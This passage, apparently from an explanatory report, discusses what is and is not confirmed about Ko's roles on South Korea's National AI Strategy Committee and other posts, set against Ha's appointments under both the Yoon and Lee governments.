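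It is unconfirmed whether Ko has had any role on the National AI Strategy Committee. He was not one of its full-time vice chairs, but he could have been one of its roughly 50 members or joined a task force. Ha's career shows that people who had served on Yoon's committee could still be appointed under Lee. However, Ha was an AI researcher with a senior job at Naver, while Ko had been the public face of a programme associated with Yoon.

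Ko has no confirmed company, university, association or advisory post in 2025 or 2026, apart from any months he spent on the National AI Committee before it ended. It is also unclear whether he kept his position at the Korea Metaverse Industry Association after Yoon appointed him in 2022, or returned to it later.
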